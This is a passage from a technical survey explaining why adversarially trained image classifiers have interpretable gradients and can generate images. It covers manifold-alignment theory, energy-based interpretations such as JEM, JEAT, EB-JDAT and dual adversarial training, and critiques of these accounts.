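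The reconstructions still resembled their targets when the targets were unlike anything in the training set, including photographs from other ImageNet classes and structured random patterns. The robust network's representation must therefore hold a good deal of general visual information that its few classes don't require.

Invariance within a distance of 3 does not guarantee any of this, because a network could be perfectly stable around every training image and behave arbitrarily between them. Engstrom and colleagues describe robust training as a prior, meaning a built-in preference for some features over others. This description fits their results, but it does not specify which features are preferred.

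### Distance to the boundary in a linear classifier

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, gave the preference a formula. They define the robustness of a classifier at an image x as the ℓ2 distance ρ(x) to the nearest image with a different label. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x, this distance is easy to work out. Adding a change e to the image changes the output by w·e. To reach the boundary, where the output is zero, w·e has to cancel w·x. The shortest change that does so runs parallel to w, and its length is

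$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

The second expression follows because the gradient of f is w. It equals the length of x times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the image, so it also measures how similar their directions are. Etmann and colleagues call it the alignment. In a linear classifier, robustness and alignment are therefore equal, and the boundary is furthest away when the gradient is parallel to the image.

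A two-pixel example illustrates meaningless directions. Suppose every image is either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the data lie on the first axis. The classifier has weights w = (1, a).

| a | Accuracy | Distance to the boundary | Share of squared gradient off the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.10 | 99% |

The classifier is perfectly accurate for every value of a. But at a = 10, an attacker can change the label by moving an image only about 0.1, almost entirely along the second pixel. Following the gradient to generate an image also changes the second pixel ten times as much as the first.

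Ordinary training leaves a at its initial value, because the loss depends on a only through a × 0 and so its derivative with respect to a is zero. Under adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of ε, the worst perturbation lowers the correct output from 1 to 1 − ε√(1 + a²). With ε = 0.5 and a = 10, the output falls to −4.0, so every attacked image gets the wrong label. With a = 0, it falls only to 0.5. Reducing a therefore lowers the adversarial loss without reducing accuracy.

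Real networks are not linear, but many are piecewise linear, and for these Etmann and colleagues derive a weaker relation. Let g be the gradient of the difference between the top class score and that of its nearest rival, and let β be the part of this difference that comes from the network's constant terms. Then

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

where ρ̃ is the distance to the boundary that one would estimate from the gradient at x. The first term on the right is the alignment of the image with g. If the β term is small, the estimated distance and this alignment are nearly equal, as in the linear case. If it is large, they can differ widely.

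They tested the relation on 16 networks for MNIST and a series of fine-tuned ResNet-50s for ImageNet, all trained with a penalty on the size of the input gradient and varying in robustness. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, though it eventually levelled off on MNIST. Across individual images, alignment and robustness were highly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet.

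On ImageNet, x·g/‖g‖ was centred near zero, and robust training only widened its spread. The gradient therefore pointed against the image in roughly half the cases, and taking the absolute value hides this. This makes the ImageNet result weak evidence for anything a person would call alignment. Adding a constant to every pixel value also changes the measure. The linear case does establish the mechanism in the two-pixel example, and that mechanism depends only on where the data lie.

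### Directions along the data and off it

Natural images are thought to lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. The directions that run along the surface at a given image form the tangent space at that image. Slanting a handwritten 3 a little or thickening its strokes leaves a plausible 3, so those changes lie in the tangent space, while speckling the background with grey dots moves the image off the surface.

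Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, proposed that adversarial training confines the loss gradient to this surface. On every dataset they tried, adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer to the estimated surface than those for standard networks.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay et al., 2022) measured how much of a classifier's gradient lies in the tangent space, the set of directions that run along the surface containing the images. It used autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short list of numbers and reconstruct it, to produce a version of MNIST that lies on a known 10-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space. A random vector would have about √(10/1024), or a tenth, of its length in the tangent space. On all six datasets tested, the gradients of standard networks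 lay more in the tangent space than random vectors would, but were still far from lying entirely within it.

When Bordt and colleagues split the gradients of a digit classifier into two parts, the part tangent to the surface had visible structure. For a 3, for instance, it was negative in the regions that would complete an 8. The remainder consisted of scattered spots, and participants in a user study also found it less structured. During ordinary training, alignment with the surface got worse as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training avoided this and improved alignment on every task. They also show that good accuracy on new images does not guarantee alignment, as the two-pixel example would suggest.

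Srinivas and colleagues then stated the connection as a theorem. Let P be the projection onto the tangent space at x and P⊥ the projection onto everything perpendicular to it. Take Gaussian noise u and keep only its perpendicular part, u_off = P⊥u. A function f, such as one of the classifier's outputs, is off-manifold robust to degree ρ₁ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\right]} \le \rho_1$$

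In words, the perpendicular part of the noise accounts for at most a share ρ₁ of the noise's effect on the output. The function has on-manifold gradient alignment to degree ρ₂ if at most a share ρ₂ of its squared gradient is perpendicular to the surface:

$$\frac{\|P^{\perp}\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \le \rho_2$$

The theorem states that for vanishingly small noise the two properties are equivalent, with ρ₁ = ρ₂. In the proof, a first-order Taylor expansion gives f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f·u. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the average of (∇f·u)² is σ²‖∇f‖², because the noise components are independent and have the same variance. The same calculation for the perpendicular part gives σ²‖P⊥∇f‖². Dividing one by the other cancels σ² and turns the first ratio into the second. In the two-pixel example, both ratios are a²/(1 + a²), as shown in the last column of the table.

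For larger noise, the equivalence holds only under assumptions about how sharply the surface curves, because a long step perpendicular to a curved surface can land on another part of it.

The proof is sound, but the theorem is close to a restatement, because it translates a property of the gradient into a property of the classifier's behaviour. Explaining the gradient property still requires knowing which classifiers are off-manifold robust and why robust training should produce them.

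### The ideal classifier and the signal manifold

To the question of which classifiers have the property, Srinivas and colleagues answer that the best possible classifier does. The Bayes-optimal classifier knows exactly how images of each class are distributed and reports the true probability of each class. The gradient of its log-probability for class i is

$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

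Each term on the right describes how the density of one class changes around x. If all of these vectors lie in the tangent space, so does any weighted sum of them, including the gradient on the left. (Linking classifiers to image densities in this way is also the basis of a separate explanation, in which a robust classifier acts as a partial model of the images themselves.)

Meeting this condition requires extra assumptions. The densities are zero off the surface, so the optimal classifier is undefined there. Srinivas and colleagues therefore substitute slightly blurred densities, like those a generative model learns, which are nonzero everywhere. They treat the gradients of these densities as tangent to the surface by definition.

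They then argue that the data manifold is still too large. In a task of telling cats from dogs, for example, the background can change naturally without affecting the answer. They call the part of an image that carries information about the label the signal and the rest the distractor. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels in each image such that the remaining pixels are statistically independent of the label.

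The distractor contributes the same vector d to every class's term in the formula above. Since the class probabilities add up to 1, its total contribution is d − Σ p(j|x)·d = 0. The gradient of the optimal classifier therefore has no background component and lies on what is called the signal manifold. This result motivates the hypothesis that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold.

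Images do not always split into signal and distractor. In ordinary MNIST the background is blank, so there is no distractor. In a large and varied collection, the background often predicts the class, so it counts as signal. By this definition, the blue sky behind the horses was also signal, at least in that dataset.

### Why robust training might produce the property

Adversarial training and gradient penalties treat all directions alike, so it is not obvious why they should flatten a classifier in some directions more than others. Srinivas and colleagues answer with the example of a gradient penalty. The perpendicular and tangent parts of the gradient are at right angles, so the training objective splits into

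$$\underbrace{L(x,y) + \lambda\|P\,\nabla f\|^2}_{\text{along the data}} \; + \; \underbrace{\lambda\|P^{\perp}\nabla f\|^2}_{\text{off the data}}$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Along the data, the classifier's output has to change somewhere between a cat and a dog, so the loss L resists flattening. Off the data there are no training images and hence no resistance, and the penalty can shrink the gradient there for free.

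For linear classifiers with a penalty on the weights, the argument is exact. The trained weights are a weighted sum of the training images, so if the images lie in a linear subspace, the gradient does too. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge having no rigorous proof. Their argument assumes that a network can adjust its behaviour along the data and off it independently. It also strictly applies to the data manifold, while the hypothesis concerns the signal manifold.

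They therefore ran experiments, training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training, each at many strengths and in ten training runs. They used an autoencoder to get a 128-dimensional estimate of the tangent space at each image. They then perturbed test images by a fixed distance, either along this space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the output probabilities changed.

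With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to perturbations off the data than to perturbations along it. As training got stronger, sensitivity off the data fell steadily while sensitivity along it stayed about the same, until the networks were more sensitive along the data than off it. Sensitivity along the data fell only at high strengths, and accuracy dropped steeply with it, as the splitting argument predicts. Gradient alignment also peaks at an intermediate strength. All three training methods gave the same pattern, which is good evidence that it does not depend on the details of any one method.

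But the reversal alone does not show that most of the gradient lies along the data. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and the estimated surface has 128 dimensions, which leaves 2,944 perpendicular to it. If a network were equally sensitive to small perturbations along the surface and perpendicular to it, 96% of its squared gradient would still be perpendicular. To split the squared gradient evenly, the network would have to be about 4.8 times as sensitive along the surface as perpendicular to it. The experiment supports the claim about relative robustness more directly than the claim that gradients lie approximately on the manifold.

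One test of the signal hypothesis added a known distractor to MNIST images by placing the letter "A" at random above or below each digit, which makes the letter irrelevant to the label. The test then added noise to only the digit or only the letter. The standard network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the adversarially trained network, whose gradients also looked perceptually aligned. The hypothesis predicts these results, though a fixed letter on a blank background is about the easiest possible distractor.

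### Where the explanations conflict

Srinivas and colleagues claim that Bayes-optimal classifiers are off-manifold robust. The 2018 model seems to contradict this. Tsipras and colleagues point out that the Bayes-optimal classifier in that model is not robust, because it has to use the weak features.

Both statements can be true because they concern different directions. The weak features in the 2018 model vary freely, so the data fill every one of those dimensions, and an attacker who shifts them never leaves the manifold. Off-manifold robustness offers no protection against that attack. (The exception is x₁, which takes only two values. Read literally, it is the one direction that leads off the data, and the robust classifier depends on it entirely. Adding a little noise to x₁ removes this oddity, and the data then fill the whole space.)

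Robust training has different effects in the two accounts. In the two-pixel example, it removes a direction that carries no information, without reducing accuracy. It lowers accuracy in the 2018 model because the directions it removes do carry information. Ilyas and colleagues note that there are settings like the first, where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training does not find it.

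On photographs, robust training probably removes some useful directions as well as useless ones. Engstrom and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 classified 57.9% of unmodified ImageNet images correctly, against 76.1% for a standard one. That drop of 18 percentage points would be hard to explain if robust training removed only useless directions.

The relabelling experiments pose a problem for the signal hypothesis because they show that photographs contain invisible patterns that predict the label. Anything that predicts the label is part of the signal by definition, so an optimal classifier would use those patterns, and they would appear in its gradient. The gradient could then lie on the signal manifold and still look meaningless to a person. The CIFAR-10 measurements cannot resolve this problem, because an autoencoder that compresses 3,072 values to 128 probably discards fine patterns. The experiment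 would then count those patterns as off the data whether or not they are informative.

### Work from 2026

Recent papers have used the idea of off-manifold robustness more than they have tested it. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites it as the theoretical reason for using adversarially trained networks to find smooth, meaningful paths between images. This assumes that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, a claim Srinivas and colleagues supported with experiments and an informal argument.

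*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) applies the idea of the signal manifold to privacy. In a model inversion attack, someone uses a face classifier's gradients to reconstruct the faces it was trained on, usually by steering an image generator. Only the part of the gradient that runs along the generator's manifold of possible outputs can steer it, and this manifold may differ from the signal manifold of the classification task. In the paper's illustrations, the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers show the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face throughout the attack. The property that makes robust gradients useful for generating images may therefore also help an attacker recover private training images.

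*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* gives a different geometric account. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a concept as the set of all images the network assigns to that concept, and attributes adversarial examples to this set having too many dimensions. For CLIP, a network that matches images to descriptions, typical members of the set for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise. Tests supported the paper's predictions that more robust networks have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and that a random image is further from a manifold with fewer dimensions.

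This would also explain why the generation loop fails on standard classifiers. If the set of images a classifier labels "bedroom" extends in nearly every direction, a small change to almost any starting image will move it into that set without making a bed appear. The evidence so far is a correlation across networks, so robust training may cause both the lower dimension and the better gradients without one producing the other.

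## Why a robust classifier behaves like a model of the images themselves

The manifold explanations describe a classifier's gradient at or very near real images, but the generation loop starts from a coloured blur and passes through many images that no camera would produce. To turn the blur into a fish, the loop has to make it look more like a fish than like anything else, and also more like a photograph. Classification only requires telling the fish apart from other things. According to a separate explanation, a robust classifier's class scores also carry information about whether an image looks like a photograph, because they act as a rough model of which images are probable.

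### From class scores to energies

An energy-based model assigns every image a number, its energy, and converts it into a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}$$

Low energy means high probability. Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z, because even at CIFAR-10's size there are about 10^7,398 possible images. But Z is the same for every image, so it cancels when we compare the probabilities of two images, and it drops out of the gradient: ∇log p(x) = −∇E(x).

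Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that any classifier already computes such energies. From the class scores S they define one energy for an image together with a label, and one for the image alone:

$$E(x,y) = -S_y(x) \qquad\qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_k \exp S_k(x)$$

The two fit together. Adding up exp(−E(x,y)) over all labels gives exp(−E(x)), just as the probability of an image is the sum of its probabilities with each label. Dividing one by the other cancels Z and gives back the softmax:

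$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)} = \frac{\exp S_y(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of this, so

$$L(x,y) = -S_y(x) + \log\sum_k \exp S_k(x) = E(x,y) - E(x)$$

For an image with class scores 2, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct, the joint energy E(x,y) is −2. The exponentials of the scores add up to 11.1, whose logarithm is 2.41, so E(x) is −2.41. The loss is −2 + 2.41 = 0.41, which matches −log 0.67, the loss computed from the softmax probability. An image with scores 5, 1 and 0 has an E(x) of −5.02, so the model assigns it about 14 times the probability of the first image.

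The gradient splits in the same way:

$$-\nabla E(x,y) = \nabla \log p(y\mid x) + \nabla \log p(x)$$

The first term makes the image more like class y than like other classes, and the second makes it more probable as an image, whatever its label. If p(x) were a good model of photographs, following the gradient of a single class score would do both.

### Training a classifier as an image model

Ordinary training gives no reason to expect a good p(x), so Grathwohl and colleagues trained for it. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) is a normal classifier network whose training maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first part is the usual cross-entropy. The second needs two opposite changes to the weights:

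$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\left[\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial\theta}\right] - \frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial\theta}$$

The last term lowers the energy of the real image x, while the term before it raises the energy of images x′ drawn from the model. Without the term that raises energy, the network could lower the energy of every image equally, leaving the energy difference between real images and noise unchanged.

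Drawing images from the model is the hard part. The usual method is Langevin sampling, which starts from noise and repeats

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla E(x_i) + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Gradient descent alone would settle in a nearby minimum. The added noise keeps the image moving, and if the steps are small enough and there are enough of them, the sampler visits images in proportion to their probability. The sampler differs from the generation loop only in adding noise, having no distance limit, and minimising a different quantity.

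In practice, Grathwohl and colleagues added so little noise that their sampling was close to plain gradient descent. They multiplied the gradient by 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, whereas the formula calls for 1.41. They chose the two values separately because this speeds up training, though it biases the sampler. They also took only 20 steps per update, usually continuing from an image saved in an earlier round.

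JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 93.6% for the same kind of network without the image term. Its samples had an FID of 38.4 and an IS of 8.76, but the IS counts only the 10% of samples with the highest class probabilities. Without that selection it was about 7.8. During training, Grathwohl and colleagues regularly had to restart diverging runs with lower learning rates or more regularization. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) compares two versions of the sampler on CIFAR-10. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses JEMs to study how closely classifiers agree with people.

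One test compared JEM with a standard classifier and an adversarially trained one. It started from noise and changed the image until each network gave "car" a probability above 0.9. The standard classifier reached that level on shapeless noise, and the adversarially trained one on images with some structure that still looked unrealistic. JEM's images contained recognisable parts of cars. JEM had never trained on attacked images, so modelling the images is another way to get meaningful gradients.

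It also brought some robustness, though far less than adversarial training achieves. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, later measured 6.11% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. The published accuracy under a weaker ℓ2 attack of 0.5 is 40.5%.

### What adversarial training does to the energy

Grathwohl and colleagues had noticed that adversarial training and energy-based training look alike, since both use gradients to find troublesome images and then correct the network at those images. Zhu and colleagues turned the likeness into an explanation of why robust classifiers can generate:

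1. An attack starts from a real image with label y and climbs the loss, E(x,y) − E(x). It finds a nearby image with a high joint energy.
2. The weight update lowers the loss at that image, which brings its joint energy down.
3. After many rounds, no steep rises remain close to the training images. The energy there is low and flat.
4. Generation descends the energy from a seed. In a robust classifier, the low regions surround real images, so the descent ends at something plausible. In a standard classifier, the low regions lie elsewhere, and the descent ends in noise.

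Training an energy-based model reaches the same result by finding low-energy points far from the data and raising their energy. Adversarial training instead lowers the energy of high-energy points near the data.

Zhu and colleagues tracked the energies through 50 epochs (passes over the data) of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Throughout training, attacks raised the average joint energy, and the weight updates that followed lowered it. The same happened on CIFAR-100. They also plotted the joint energy around a single photograph, along two random directions. The standard classifier's energy was high at the photograph and changed sharply around it. The adversarially trained classifier's energy was lower and smoother, though its lowest point was still some distance from the photograph.

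The tracking supports the first two steps well, although an attack on the loss would be expected to raise the joint energy anyway. The plot is weaker evidence for the third step. It covers two directions out of 3,072 at one image, and a lower energy in one network than in another means little. Only differences within a network are meaningful, because adding a constant to all of its energies changes Z but leaves every probability the same.

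The fourth step has a larger gap. Training against attacks of a given size flattens the energy within that distance of the data. It does not make the energy slope down towards the data from further away, and a seed can start at dozens of times that distance. Energy-based training covers those distant regions because its samples start from noise. In adversarial training, the slope there has to come from how the network generalises. Engstrom and colleagues filled the same gap by calling robust training a prior.

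Indirect support comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found that training on images with enough random noise also produces a classifier that can generate recognisable objects. They interpret the noise as a blind attack, which must be larger than an adversarial one because it rarely points in the direction in which energy rises fastest.

### The same loss with any image density

A more basic objection concerns the energies themselves. Take any function g that assigns a number to an image, and add g(x) to every class score:

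$$S'_k(x) = S_k(x) + g(x)$$

Adding g(x) to every class score leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Both energies fall by g(x), so their difference, the loss, does not change. This is true at every image, including attacked ones, so the worst perturbation and the adversarial loss also stay the same. But the image density becomes proportional to p(x)·exp(g(x)), and by choosing g we can turn it into any density we like.

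For example, if a photograph and a patch of static both have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model assigns them equal probability. If the network instead gives the static scores of 12, 11 and 10, the loss for the first class is still 0.41, but the static becomes about 22,000 times as probable as the photograph. No attack or classification test could reveal the difference. The adversarial training objective alone therefore cannot determine a model of the images.

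Adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves a softmax classifier's predictions unchanged. Grathwohl and colleagues used this freedom in JEM to model the density of the images. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the addition changes the gradient of each class score by ∇g, so the gradient can take any form without affecting the predictions.

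An attacker can raise the loss by exploiting the two-pixel classifier's weight on the pixel that never varied, but cannot raise it through g, so adversarial training does not push the classifier to remove g.

Zhu and colleagues' own measurements fit the objection. While weight updates steadily lowered the joint energy of attacked images, their effect on E(x) fluctuated around zero, sometimes up and sometimes down. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose each class score could move independently by a small step η against the gradient of the loss. The two energies would then change by

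$$\Delta E(x,y) = -\eta\,(1-p_y) \qquad\qquad \Delta E(x) = -\eta\left(p_y - \sum_k p_k^2\right)$$

The joint energy always falls. E(x) falls when the network already ranks the correct class first, and usually rises when it doesn't. With probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it falls by 0.15η if the first class is correct and rises by 0.42η if the third is. A batch of attacked images contains both kinds, so the changes partly cancel. (Real class scores share nearly all their weights and do not move independently, so this is only a rough guide.)

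The objection also changes what the energy account can explain. Santurkar and colleagues' loop descends the loss, and the loss does not depend on g. Whatever density a network happens to have, the loop generates the same images. In energy terms it follows

$$-\nabla L = -\nabla E(x,y) + \nabla E(x)$$

so it lowers the joint energy but also pushes E(x) up, away from images that the model treats as probable in general. A good image model should do the opposite. If these images look realistic, the realism must come from p(y|x), not from p(x).

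Zhu and colleagues therefore dropped the second term and descended the joint energy alone, which means following the gradient of the class score. On the same robust classifier, this produced better-looking ships, in line with what Simonyan and colleagues had found for an ordinary network. The two methods took similar steps early in generation, when the gradient of the joint energy was larger than that of E(x) and so dominated the step. Later the two gradients became similar in size, as expected once the target's probability approaches 1 and the two energies nearly coincide.

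This improvement does depend on g, so it implies that g is not arbitrary in the networks people train in practice, and is at least not very harmful.

### Replies to the objection

*A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) interprets adversarial training as a biased form of maximum likelihood, in which attacked images replace samples from the model, according to the summary in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This interpretation explains why adversarial training might change a classifier in a similar way to energy-based training. It does not answer the objection, because the adversarial loss still has the same value for every g.

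In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the Lens of Energy-Based Models*, Mirza and colleagues (2024) studied trained networks instead. According to Yin and colleagues, they found that the best robust classifiers have a smooth E(x) around natural images. When a network overfits and its robustness no longer carries over to new images, the values of E(x) at the original and attacked images diverge. This is a better reply because it concerns the solutions that training finds rather than every solution the loss permits. But it is a correlation, and having a smooth E(x) near the data is much weaker than having a correct density.

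In their study, untargeted attacks raised E(x,y), as Zhu and colleagues reported, but lowered E(x). Taken as a model of images without labels, the network therefore assigned the attacked image a higher probability than the original. The attacked image is improbable, or "high energy", only when paired with its correct label.

A third reply is that adversarial training limits how steep the class scores can be, which would also limit g. Yin and colleagues base this on a theorem by Roth and colleagues, which equates adversarial training with a penalty on the largest factor by which a small change to the image can change the class scores. Every class score's gradient must then be short. But the theorem assumes a loss that measures changes in the scores directly. Cross-entropy stays the same when every score changes by the same amount, so the bound does not strictly carry over to g.

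Still, their experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained an ImageNet classifier to model images as well as classify them, once with attacks on its classification loss and once without. The gradient of the correct class's score stayed moderate with the attacks, but without them its squared length grew by orders of magnitude late in training.

### JEAT: adding a density to adversarial training

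If adversarial training leaves the image density open, one can add a term that determines it. Zhu and colleagues did this with Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT), which makes two changes to adversarial training. Its attack raises E(x,y) alone, in a single signed step from a random start. The weights then minimise

$$-\log p(x_{\text{adv}}, y) = -\log p(y\mid x_{\text{adv}}) - \log p(x_{\text{adv}})$$

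where x_adv is the attacked image. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second depends on g, and they estimate its gradient with Langevin sampling, as in JEM. To generate, they descend E(x,y) with a little noise.

On CIFAR-10, JEAT reached an IS of 8.80 and an FID of 38.2, compared with 7.50 and 60.9 for Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifier. But JEM, which does not train on attacked images, scored 8.66 and 38.4. The density term alone therefore gives nearly all of the gain over adversarial training. Adding the attacks mainly improved robustness. It raised accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 from JEM's 6.11% to 30.55%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 92.90% to 85.16%.

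The 7.50 is also a low baseline. Yin and colleagues generated images with another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, starting from unrelated photographs instead of blurs. Those images had an IS of 9.58 and an FID of 28.4, both better than JEAT's. The choice of network and seeds can evidently affect the scores more than the difference between these two training methods.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to measure directly how well each network's energy matches the real density. They used the score-matching objective

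$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla E(x,y)\|^2 - \mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 E(x,y)\right]$$

averaged over real images. Up to a constant that depends only on the data, J is half the mean squared distance between the model's score (the gradient of its log density) and the true one. It was 6.97 for a standard classifier, 2.83 after adversarial training, 0.33 for JEM and 0.023 for JEAT, which is the order that the energy account predicts.

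However, a completely flat energy, which treats static and photographs as equally probable, has J = 0. At face value, all four networks did worse than that. J may have fallen only because the energy got flatter, not because it came closer to the density of real images.

### EB-JDAT: matching three energies

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the joint energies of clean (unmodified), attacked and generated images. In adversarially trained networks, clean and attacked images had nearly the same energies, but generated images did not. Compared with those networks, joint energy-based models (JEMs) had a smaller energy gap between clean and generated images but a larger one between clean and attacked images.

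| CIFAR-10 network | Mean energy gap, clean to attacked | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM, a later JEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial training | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES, a variant of it | 1.01 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 66.12% |

Ordering the networks by gap matches their order by robustness exactly, but this partly follows from how the gap is defined. The gap is how far an attack lowers the correct class's score, and a network is harder to fool when that score hardly moves.

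Their method, EB-JDAT, tries to bring all three energies together. It models a clean image x, an attacked copy x̃ and the label jointly, which splits the objective into three parts:

$$\log p(y\mid \tilde{x}, x) + \log p(\tilde{x}\mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first is robust classification, and the last is JEM's density term. In the middle one, an attack looks for the perturbed copy whose energy exceeds the original's by the most, and training reduces that difference. Because the two energies belong to different images, g no longer cancels.

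On CIFAR-10, the best version classified 90.39% of unmodified images correctly and 66.30% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, here with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its FID was 27.42. (The paper's introduction gives 68.76% for AutoAttack, but its tables list that figure under PGD.) Jiang and colleagues also switched the parts on one at a time, in a version built on a different JEM:

| Parts of the objective | Accuracy | Under AutoAttack | FID |
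|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classification only | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.5 |
| + attacked images' energy | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.6 |
| + image density | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.7 |

These three networks differ by less than two percentage points in robustness, but the first has an FID four times as high as the others. The logit-shift objection predicts this gap, because the sampler descends the energy, which depends on g, and the classification loss leaves g undetermined. Matching the energies of clean and attacked images, without the density term, was enough to produce most of the improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the first network's training collapsed at epoch 41, while the others ran to the end.

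The table also casts doubt on whether the energy terms are the source of the robustness. Among the earlier methods tested that train without extra generated images, the best reached 55.52% under AutoAttack with the same architecture. Methods that add a million or more generated images reached up to 63.38%. The paper's own network uses no generated images and reached 62.96% with both energy terms switched off, so something else in the set-up must account for most of its lead over the earlier methods that also train without them.

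FID in these comparisons depends heavily on the sampler. Jiang and colleagues note that a network from Mirza and colleagues scores an FID of 30.74 with one method of choosing seeds and 177.92 with another.

### Dual adversarial training

Yin and colleagues replaced Langevin sampling altogether. They first released their method in 2025, in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*. Each update attacks a batch of training images in the usual way and trains the network to classify them. It also runs the generation loop. Starting from an unrelated photograph x₀, it picks a class y′ at random and takes up to T steps of fixed length down the joint energy E(x,y′), with no limit on the distance. The network then learns to distinguish the result, x_T, from a real image x:

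$$L_{\text{gen}} = -\log \sigma(-E(x)) - \log\left(1-\sigma(-E(x_T))\right)$$

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ(−E(x)) is used as the probability that an image is real. This training method is much like a GAN in which a single network both generates the images and detects them. It is also more stable than JEM's, with no divergence in repeated runs, because σ levels off at extreme energies and the gradients there shrink.

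They usually started from a network that had already gone through adversarial training, and added the generative term only for a short second stage.

| Network | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10, dual | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, dual | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
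| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training | 78.25% | 59.40% | 44.46 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L, dual | 76.58% | 57.94% | 4.11 |

(The attacks were ℓ2 with a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 for ResNet-50, and ℓ∞ with a budget of 4/255 for ConvNeXt-L, a larger and more recent architecture. The CIFAR-10 figures are not comparable with EB-JDAT's, because an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74.)

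For ResNet-50, the second stage took less than one pass over ImageNet and more than halved the FID without changing robust accuracy. Since so little extra training was enough, an adversarially trained network must already contain most of what is needed to generate images. This is good evidence for a moderate version of the energy account, in which robust training builds suitable features but leaves the energies only roughly right.

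The ConvNeXt-L results are harder to reconcile with the stronger version of the claim. Yin and colleagues searched for the number of generation steps that gave each network the best FID, and for the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L it was zero. Its FID of 44.46 is that of the unrelated photographs it started from, and changing them to raise its class scores made the FID worse. After about one more pass over the data with the generative term, the network was almost as robust and reached an FID of 4.11. The search used ℓ2 steps on a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but high robustness was clearly not enough for it to generate good images.

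Training the second stage with ℓ2 attacks instead gave the best FID, 3.29, with an accuracy of 75.78%. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, this matches one specialised generator (3.30) and is worse than the best (1.73). The FID somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers selected both the final weights and the number of steps by FID, and the loop starts from real photographs, which already have realistic textures. On CIFAR-10, a network that started from pure noise in both training and generation had an FID of about 12. This was worse than the 7.57 of the best version that started from photographs, but far better than adversarial training alone.

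The generative term can reduce both accuracy and robustness. Raising T from 15 to 30 lowered ResNet-50's FID further, to 5.28, but also reduced its accuracy to 55.96% and its robust accuracy to 37.14%. If adversarial training already modelled images completely, adding an explicit image term should not have this effect.

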